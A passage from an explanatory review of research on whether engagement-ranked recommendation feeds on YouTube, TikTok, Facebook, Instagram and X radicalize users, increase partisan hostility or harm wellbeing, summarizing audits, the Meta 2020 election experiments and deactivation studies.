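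Comments also don't show how someone found a video, so the researchers collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated viewers who clicked on them at random. About one in 25 simulated viewers who started from an Alt-lite channel and followed five of YouTube's suggested channels came across an Alt-right channel. Among those who followed suggested videos instead, about one in 2,000 did. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that radicalization was happening on YouTube but that their work provided little insight into why.

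They had collected the recommendations without logging in, so YouTube was not tailoring them to anyone's history. *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), by Ledwich and Zaitsev, also simulated logged-out viewers and reached the opposite conclusion about the algorithm. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes two more audits that used accounts with no history, in which 5% and 16% of the paths that began at moderate channels led to extreme ones. It argues that such audits probably underestimate the problem, because real users' clicks influence what they see next. Researchers can instead train automated accounts, known as sock puppets, on partisan videos first, but they can easily give a sock puppet a more extreme viewing history than any real person has.

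Most early research suggested that YouTube's recommender was at least partly responsible for leading people to extremist content. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, covers seven studies of such content, six of which implicated the recommender. In one, viewers could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks.

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that viewing of such videos from recommendations had fallen by 50%, and by 70% when viewers didn't subscribe to the channel. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* that nobody had independently tested those figures against people's behaviour. The change also makes it hard to compare earlier and later audits. If a study from 2021 finds no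 rabbit holes, YouTube may have removed them or they may never have been common, and nobody can rebuild the old system to find out.

### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) includes data from the years before the change. It uses browsing records from 309,813 Americans on a panel run by the market research company Nielsen. The panel members watched 21 million videos between January 2016 and December 2019. Far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, but the number of people who mainly watched such channels for their news did not grow.

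About 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video and 8% came from the homepage, so recommendations could account for up to about 44%. Another 41% came from other websites. For mainstream left-leaning channels, recommendations could account for more of the views, up to about 51%. These figures leave out some recommendations that people opened in background tabs. People who mainly watched far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites.

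Far-right videos were no more common late in a viewing session or in longer sessions, although they should have been if the recommender were leading people to extremes. But 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, and Russell describes a change that builds up over many sessions, so the monthly data are more relevant to his claim. Most viewers stayed with the same kind of political channel from month to month, and those who switched moved from right to left more often than the reverse. This is evidence against a general drift to the far right even before 2019, although Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not see which videos YouTube had recommended.

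Chen and colleagues recruited 1,181 Americans who had answered surveys and agreed to install a browser extension, which recorded what they watched on YouTube and what it suggested to them between July and December 2020. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized.

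Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video and 6% any extremist one. About seven people, 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. In a 2018 survey, 851 of the participants had answered questions that measured hostility towards women, and higher scores strongly predicted more viewing of both types of channel. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of alternative views, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%.

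Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

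The figure in the last row is low, but YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States, and 3% of them would be 7.5 million people. The researchers call their count a lower bound. It also excludes anyone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation years earlier and then subscribed. Their later viewing looks like their own choice, and so might the hostile attitudes they reported in 2018. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may already have radicalized susceptible people before 2019.

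### Separating the algorithm from the viewer

To measure the recommender's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by using automated accounts to imitate real viewers. They took 125 viewing histories from a newer Nielsen panel, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video, and one a random video from the homepage.

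The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people they copied. The difference was small for centrists, grew with the viewer's partisanship, and was greatest for the heaviest far-right viewers. A smaller experiment with far-left histories gave similar results. The centrists matter most for Russell's claim, because a recommender that pushes people outwards should have moved the accounts copying them away from the centre, and this one did not.

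The team also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. After 30 far-right videos, some accounts switched to watching videos from a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and it adjusted more slowly when the account had watched 120 far-right videos first.

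These experiments ran in early 2023, so they are not evidence about YouTube before 2019. They also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between the real viewer and the copies as the viewer's own preference, but years of recommendations could have influenced that preference. The comparison shows that YouTube was not leading these viewers to more extreme videos at the time, but not how they came to like far-right videos.

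Sock puppets trained on partisan videos gave somewhat different results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit by Haroon and colleagues that used 100,000 such accounts. The audit found that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to extreme videos, but the videos became only slightly more extreme as an account followed more recommendations. Liu and colleagues also analysed YouTube's recommendations without personalization and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

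### Giving people a filter bubble

Liu and colleagues also tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from either side. Half of the participants saw two recommendations from each side of the issue, while the rest saw three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

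The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant effects were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth, people watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the increase in extremity made no difference.

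This was a weak test of long-term persuasion. The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, or about a quarter to half of one video out of the four each person chose. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, whereas participants in the X study, where switching to the algorithm did change some opinions, used it for seven weeks. Liu and colleagues say that they cannot rule out effects from months of exposure or in a small group of susceptible people. Their results are evidence against the idea that a brief run of slanted recommendations is enough to radicalize most viewers.

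### Short videos and teenage accounts

TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels choose the next video for the viewer, who has less control than on the version of YouTube that most of this research examined. Even so, the recent audits don't show a general push towards extreme content. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) started from videos about the Taiwanese election and the South China Sea dispute, and found that recommendations drifted away from politics towards cheerful or neutral entertainment.

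On TikTok the result depended on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts with American addresses and stated ages of 18 to 24. A language model decided which videos suited each account's assigned interest. The account watched those to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. In one group, each account started with 25 videos on one side of a controversial topic, then scrolled for about an hour a day for 15 days, engaging with cooking videos as well. The eight accounts assigned to each topic received these totals:

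| Topic | Videos about it in 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Accounts that had liked anti-vaccine videos saw an average of two more videos about vaccines. Cooking videos came to dominate their feeds, as they did for the climate and flat-earth accounts. Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity alone cannot explain this, because vaccine hashtags were about as popular as those for US politics. The political accounts were in a filter bubble, since they mostly kept getting videos from their own side, but there was no drift over time that would suggest a rabbit hole.

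Four other accounts engaged equally with both sides of US politics. About 85% of the political videos they were shown opposed the right at the start, and about 90% did at the end. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States in January 2026 may partly explain this. Audits around the 2024 election had found that TikTok favoured the right, in one case even for accounts that began with left-leaning videos. Such a reversal is consistent with what *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found, which is that earlier results were hard to reproduce and did not stay valid for long.

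Tests using accounts registered as teenagers have produced more worrying results. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) used accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram with stated ages of 13 and 18, and manually assessed 3,000 videos. When the accounts were used only for scrolling, 15% of the videos YouTube showed to 13-year-olds were harmful, compared with about 8% for 18-year-olds. The first harmful video appeared on the younger accounts after about three minutes on average. However, "harmful" covered much more than political extremism, and scrolling alone gives a recommender little information about a user. The result is therefore better evidence of poor moderation than of a system that leads teenagers step by step to worse videos.

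Some studies that Eltaher and colleagues review come closer to testing that. Regehr and colleagues found that misogynistic videos became four times as common on TikTok within five days. An Australian study found that YouTube, and Shorts in particular, recommended more radical videos to accounts posing as boys and young men as those accounts liked and followed mainstream and extreme influencers. This looks like a rabbit hole, but it is weaker evidence that the system led the accounts to extreme videos, because they sought out some of the extreme material themselves.

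The evidence on age is also mixed, since Pecher and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in harmful content between young people's and adults' TikTok accounts. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* was published in 2025, but it examines short videos that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok recommended to 396 profiles of children and teenagers in April and May 2023.

### Are extremists easier to predict?

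Automated accounts have no tastes for a recommender to change, so these audits cannot test why making users more extreme might serve a system's objective. Russell's explanation assumes that extremists' clicks are more predictable. The YouTube studies provide some indirect, mixed evidence on this.

In the 2016–2019 browsing data, over 70% of people who watched political news got at least 80% of it from just one of six types of channel, such as left, centre or far right. Far-right viewers were a small minority, so this figure mostly describes people with mainstream tastes. Many people on YouTube watched little political news except from centrist channels, although Russell found die-hard centrists hard to imagine. A recommender could predict the type of channel these viewers would choose about as easily as an extremist's.

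Chen and colleagues' data fit the premise better. When people were watching an extremist video, 54% of the recommendations they saw were for alternative or extremist videos, but 74% of the recommendations they followed were. For people watching an alternative video, the figures were 50% and 54%. People watching extremist videos were therefore more selective, and it would have been easier to predict that they would click on something similar next. But very few people did most of the extremist viewing, and the comparison doesn't include viewers with other strong interests, such as cricket.

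In Liu and colleagues' experiments, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, which would be about 55% of the time instead of 50% if the recommendations were balanced. The difference may be small partly because people often couldn't tell a video's politics from its thumbnail. The participants were also ordinary partisans, not extremists, and the comparison couldn't include moderates because they had no side of their own.

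The evidence that extremists engage more is stronger. In the browsing data, the far-right audience watched up to nearly twice as much political video per person each month as people who preferred left, centre or right channels. In 2018, Alt-right channels received nearly one comment for every five views, the highest rate of any group Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied. A recommender could gain from such users even if Russell's premise were false. But in the 2023 experiment, YouTube's recommendations led away from the videos these viewers watched most.

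## Do engagement-ranked feeds increase hostility between political camps?

A person can come to despise the other party without watching an extreme video, for example by reading insults from their own side every day. This hostility, or affective polarization, is therefore a separate test of Russell's harm claim. In the Twitter audit, readers felt worse about the other side after seeing tweets the algorithm had chosen, but they reported this moments after reading each tweet. Several large experiments have tested whether people's feelings differ after days or months on a different feed.

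### Three experiments with Meta

For the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with its own researchers. Three of these experiments changed what people saw for three months, starting in late September. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, another removed all reshared posts, and a third showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to the changed feed or the normal one.

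Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, was a lead author on the chronological and reshare experiments. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) gives their samples and main results, and Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) lists the changes in the feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the remaining experiment, which used Facebook's estimates of users' politics to sort friends, pages and groups into "like-minded" sources, "cross-cutting" sources from the other side, and sources that were neither.

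| | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | About 23,000 on Facebook | 23,377 on Facebook |
| Like-minded share of Facebook feed (normally 53.7%) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting share (normally 20.7%) | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Uncivil posts on Facebook | Down by almost half | Not listed | Down from 3.15% to 2.81% of views |
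| Posts from untrustworthy sources | Up by more than two thirds on Facebook | Down | Down from 0.76% to 0.55% of views (repeat posters of misinformation) |
| Political content | Up | Political news down sharply | Down slightly |
| Time on the platform | Down substantially | Down | No significant change |
| Affective polarization | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

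The chronological feed changed several things at once, some of which may have offset one another. People saw less incivility but more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources. They also used the platforms less, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where other recommender systems selected what they watched. Even so, Guess and his co-authors wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects" on polarization, as quoted in Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023).

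Removing reshares reduced the misinformation people saw, but it unexpectedly removed a lot of accurate news too, because most of the political news on Facebook arrived through reshares and more of it came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Participants became worse at identifying recent news events. Their feelings about the two parties stayed the same.

Nyhan and colleagues ranked everything from like-minded sources lower, including holiday photographs, because politics made up so little of most feeds. A typical participant with the normal feed saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. With the changed feed, a typical participant saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the replacement posts came from sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting. Participants with the changed feed were also more likely to engage with the like-minded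 posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with the cross-cutting ones.

The researchers measured eight political outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. For seven of them, the estimated effect was no larger than 0.03 SD in either direction, and the researchers could rule out effects beyond about 0.1 SD. The estimate for the eighth, how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was less precise, at 0.056 SD towards more consistency, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. None of 272 comparisons between subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

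Cutting like-minded posts by a third for three months had no measurable effect on polarization. This is strong evidence against the popular theory that echo chambers, where users hear only from their own side, cause polarization. Extreme echo chambers were also less common than the theory suggests, since only about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

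### The emergency changes

The most serious criticism of the chronological experiment came a year later. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that during the experiment Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud after the election. The control group therefore used an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the time, and the published paper did not report this.

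Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the effect of Facebook's temporary changes. From election day, 3 November 2020, until the following March, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than at other times. Guess's team had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The temporary changes may account for a considerable part of that difference, which readers could have taken as evidence that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

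By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain almost half of the difference between the two feeds. Suppose they lowered the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, that share would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22% lower instead of 40.9% lower. The changes affected only about the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks, which would make the correction smaller. But Bagchi and colleagues note that false claims may have surged after the election. If so, the changes lowered the share by more than 24%, and the correction should be larger.

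The criticism is mainly about misinformation, but it also affects the polarization result. Under Facebook's usual ranking, the control group might have seen angrier or less reliable posts, and the chronological feed might have looked better by comparison. The size of any difference is unknown, because the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public. This is less of a problem for the other two experiments. In each, the treatment and control groups both used the ranked feed, so the emergency changes presumably reached both.

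Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Science published a letter from them alongside the criticism. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor and the project's appointed independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. His account makes deliberate concealment unlikely. It also shows that the outside academics had little control over what they were measuring, since the company can change its algorithm at any time without registering the change anywhere.

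### Meta's role

Critics have also questioned whether to trust research that Meta helped design. The safeguards were better than in most research done with companies. The academics registered their analysis plans in advance and took no money from Meta, and their lead authors had the final say over the text. Meta could not block publication, and it could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds.

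Wagner still concluded that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer reports, but Wagner also called the studies rigorous, carefully checked and transparent. Both judgements can be right. Meta's influence is a reason to wonder which experiments the team never ran, such as one that raised the amount of hostile content or compared old versions of the ranking formula. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the measurements from the experiments it did run.

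### Too late and too short?

By 2020, many participants had used Facebook for over a decade. Guess acknowledged in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that three months is long for an experiment in political communication but short compared with the years in which the platform might already have influenced people's opinions. Nyhan and colleagues concede the same point and call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users.

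Two pieces of evidence count against this explanation, though neither is conclusive. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook. If years of use had made people's opinions immovable, those who had joined recently should have responded more. Gauthier and colleagues could move X users onto the algorithm as well as off it, and they found that seven weeks on it changed some political opinions but not affective polarization. Past exposure can explain why turning an algorithm off has no effect more easily than it can explain why turning one on has none.

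Another objection is that both groups still saw posts written for the old ranking. Clementson raised it about experiments on scattered users in general. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that even an experiment of this size could not alter the platform's history or its effects on people who make content, and Milli and colleagues make the same point about creators' incentives. A larger sample would not answer this objection, which identifies where an effect could have been missed but provides no evidence that one exists.

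### Moving hostile posts up and down

The Meta experiments changed the order or sources of posts, which only incidentally changed how much hostile content users saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed that exposure directly, without X's cooperation. *Science* published a revised version of their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025.

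They recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened X's "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features. These included hostility towards the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgements of political facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. (Piccardi and colleagues call such posts expressions of "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity".)

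The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline. For the remaining seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group. It inserted extra hostile posts into the feeds of another group, using posts from other participants' feeds that matched the user's politics. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. In all, 1,256 people finished the experiment.

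The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 to 100 degrees. They had also answered the same question in short surveys that appeared among the posts. The table shows each group's difference from its control group, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
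| Change in hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other side, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth towards the other side, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

Each day-after result would be weak evidence on its own, since both intervals come close to zero, but they are more convincing together because two separate samples moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

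Before the changes, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Cutting hostile posts by 91% removes about 15 a day, while raising them by 23% adds only about four. Yet the two changes had effects of about the same size on warmth. Perhaps adding one attack from a person's own side does more harm than removing one does good. Nyhan and colleagues had suspected something similar about like-minded posts, and for ethical reasons they had tested only a reduction. But the confidence intervals are so wide that the effects could also be similar by chance.

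The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in the feed. A final survey of how often people had felt various emotions over the past week found no significant difference, and Piccardi and colleagues think the effects were probably short-lived. They did not check whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the next day.

### Why both results can be true

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, says the X experiment directly challenges the results of the Meta experiments. Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University of Rome, argues on the same page that it helps to reconcile the evidence. In his view, experiments that change which side people hear from often have little effect, while those that target animosity have a measurable one.

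The numbers support Quattrociocchi. Reducing like-minded sources on Facebook removed about 1.2 uncivil posts a day from a participant's feed, while Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 hostile posts a day. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but hardly by enough to explain a twelvefold gap. The feeds were also very different to begin with, as political posts made up about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw and 32% of what the participants on X saw. Piccardi and colleagues had excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, which removed about a quarter of the people they screened, and had recruited only people who identified with a party.

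Sample size cannot explain the difference, because the Meta experiments were much larger. If people's ratings of the other side have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the 2.11-degree change on X is about 0.1 SD. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 SD. If reducing like-minded sources had changed polarization as much as removing hostile posts did on X, the experiment would very probably have detected it.

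Timing may matter too. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings during a week of feed changes and the day after, in a summer of daily news about the presidential campaign. The Meta surveys came after the 2020 election, when participants had spent at least six weeks on their new feeds. If people adjust to a calmer feed, or if a dispute over an election result outweighs other influences, an effect present in the first week might have disappeared by then. The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues suggests that some effect can last, since their alternative rankings were still narrowing the gap between the parties by about 1.5 degrees when it ended.

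None of this proves that engagement ranking is what makes people hostile. Piccardi and colleagues compared X's feed with the same feed after they had removed most of its hostile posts, which no ordinary alternative would do. A chronological feed contains whatever the user's chosen accounts write, and people who follow politics closely tend to follow some very angry accounts. Suppose a chronological feed holds a quarter fewer hostile posts than the ranked one, and that warmth changes in proportion. Switching to it would then raise warmth by about 0.6 degrees, which an experiment like the one by Gauthier and colleagues could easily miss. (The strong reaction to a few extra posts in the X experiment suggests that the response may not be proportional, so this is only a guide to the scale.)

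Piccardi and colleagues suspect that engagement ranking already amplifies hostile posts, because their participants engaged more with political posts than with others. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, so in their data ranking by engagement would favour political posts in general, not hostile ones in particular. Platforms can also override that tendency. In 2020 Facebook's ranked feed contained less politics than the chronological one, and Guess and colleagues took this as a sign that the algorithm was holding political content back, or at least not promoting it. A feed's effect on hostility therefore depends on how much hostile material it delivers, which can vary greatly among feeds that rank by engagement.

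### How large is two degrees?

Piccardi and colleagues describe their effects as equal to about three years of change in American polarization. Stray and colleagues put the long-run rise at about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, the 2.11-degree effect would equal three and a half years of change, with a confidence interval from three months to almost seven years.

The comparison with three years of national change is useful for scale, but the national figure describes a lasting change in a whole population. The experiment measured a change in some heavy users of political feeds after a week of calmer posts, and that change may have faded within days. According to the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, Americans rated their own party about 27 degrees warmer than the other in 1978 and about 56 degrees warmer in 2020, an increase of about 29 degrees. Removing nine tenths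 of the hostile posts from a political X feed changed warmth by about 7% of that increase.

Much of the increase in polarization cannot be due to ranked feeds, because it was already under way in the 1980s and 1990s, before any of these platforms existed.

### Other countries and older people

Polarization has not risen everywhere that people adopted social media, as it should have if social media were its main cause. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared trends in 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. The United States had the largest increase, five countries had smaller increases, and polarization fell in the other six, including Germany, Sweden and Norway. People in all 12 countries took up the internet and social media, so these technologies cannot be enough by themselves to make political camps hate each other.

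Ranked feeds could still play a smaller role in increasing hostility. Most of a 40-year trend predates them, and a fall in the 1980s could hide a rise after 2010. Feeds might also do more damage in a country with two dominant parties than in one where several parties have to form coalitions. Stray and colleagues cite other research that finds long-term increases outside the United States, so the choice of countries and measures affects the result.

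The same three economists had earlier compared U.S. age groups. Between the mid-1990s and 2016, polarization rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people were much less likely to use the internet or social media. This counts against Russell's harm claim, because hostility rose at least as fast among people who rarely used these feeds.

Television is a plausible alternative explanation for that generation. Guess told Grossmann that research had tended to find somewhat stronger political effects from television than from social media, and that Americans still spent far more time on television. He added that few studies had credibly measured social media's effects.

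The age comparison is strong evidence that direct exposure to feeds was not the main cause of the rise up to 2016. It is weaker evidence for the years since, when many more older people have joined Facebook. It also cannot detect influence that reaches people indirectly. Members of Congress became ruder on Twitter in the 2010s, and television news often reports what politicians post there. A retired viewer with no account could have become more hostile partly because of posts that a ranking algorithm had rewarded. In a comparison between users and non-users, that viewer's hostility would look like evidence that social media was not the cause.

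## Do these systems harm wellbeing?

A feed can make people anxious, envious or short of sleep, even if they never read about politics. They might feel better if they used social media less, or if they stayed on the same platform and it stopped ranking posts by engagement. These harms support the argument about fixed objectives only if the ranking causes them, and most experiments have tested the effects of using a platform rather than the effects of its ranking.

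### Paying people to quit

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow and their colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who deactivated reported being slightly happier and slightly more satisfied with their lives, and slightly less depressed and anxious. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports the overall improvement in wellbeing as 0.09 standard deviations. They also became less polarized on policy, though their feelings about the other party did not clearly change.

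Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report a much larger experiment, which they ran with Meta before the 2020 election. They paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks. Everyone else got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups had tried quitting and knew that the study was about it. Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The results below are for people who stayed off because of the payment:

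| | Quit Facebook | Quit Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in mood | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Daily time on that app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | No clear change |
| Group with the largest improvement | People over 35 | Women aged 18–24 (0.111 SD) |

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move someone from the middle of the group past about 2% of its members. That is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. After the team corrected for the number of outcomes, the Instagram result did not meet the significance threshold they had set in advance. They had not planned the comparisons by age and gender, so another study would need to confirm the result for young women.

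People who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram with its competitors, several of which also rank by engagement. If engagement ranking makes people unhappy on every app that uses it, much of the harm would not show up in this comparison. The small improvement among those who quit presumably came from avoiding something people encounter more on Instagram than on other apps.

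The 2020 experiment did not support the earlier finding on politics. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that quitting had little or no effect on people's political views or their opinions of the opposing party.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and those who agreed to stop using the platform for $25 a week may have valued it less than most users do. The study also took place in the weeks before a presidential election, which is an unusual time, although people more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more from quitting.

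### Facebook before it had a feed

The strongest evidence that a social network can damage mental health comes from early Facebook, which had no feed to rank. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to everyone. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health.

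Braghieri and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a score for poor mental health rises from 50 to 53 at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 50 to 51 at a college that is still waiting. The one-point rise at the second college is used to estimate how much the score would have risen at the first without Facebook, so Facebook's estimated effect is the other two points. This works only if the scores at both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. They therefore also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time.

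Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, equivalent to raising the share with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect grew with longer exposure, at least over the two and a half years the data cover. It was larger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or weren't in a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. The researchers conclude that it probably made students unhappy by letting them compare their social lives with other people's.

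*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the site had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. Engagement ranking therefore cannot have caused this harm. A ranked feed could make such comparisons worse, for instance by showing the most admired holiday photographs, but it could also replace acquaintances' photographs with videos by strangers whom users don't expect to match.

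Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. They say this estimate rests on relatively strong assumptions, and their data predate most features of today's platforms.

### How much use is a failure of self-control?

People may use social media more than they want to, even if it does not make them unhappy. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

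To test for habit, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, about a fifth of the original reduction.

To test self-control, they let another group set daily time limits that the app would enforce from the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. Someone who expected to follow their own plans without the limits would have no reason to pay for them.

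The researchers put these results into a model of how people choose, and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. This excess corresponds to the overrun in the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, where the reflective self foresees it. But in the original paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. Real users may therefore keep opening an app for longer than the model predicts.

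People can use something too much and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users. In their experiment, the payments improved overall wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant.

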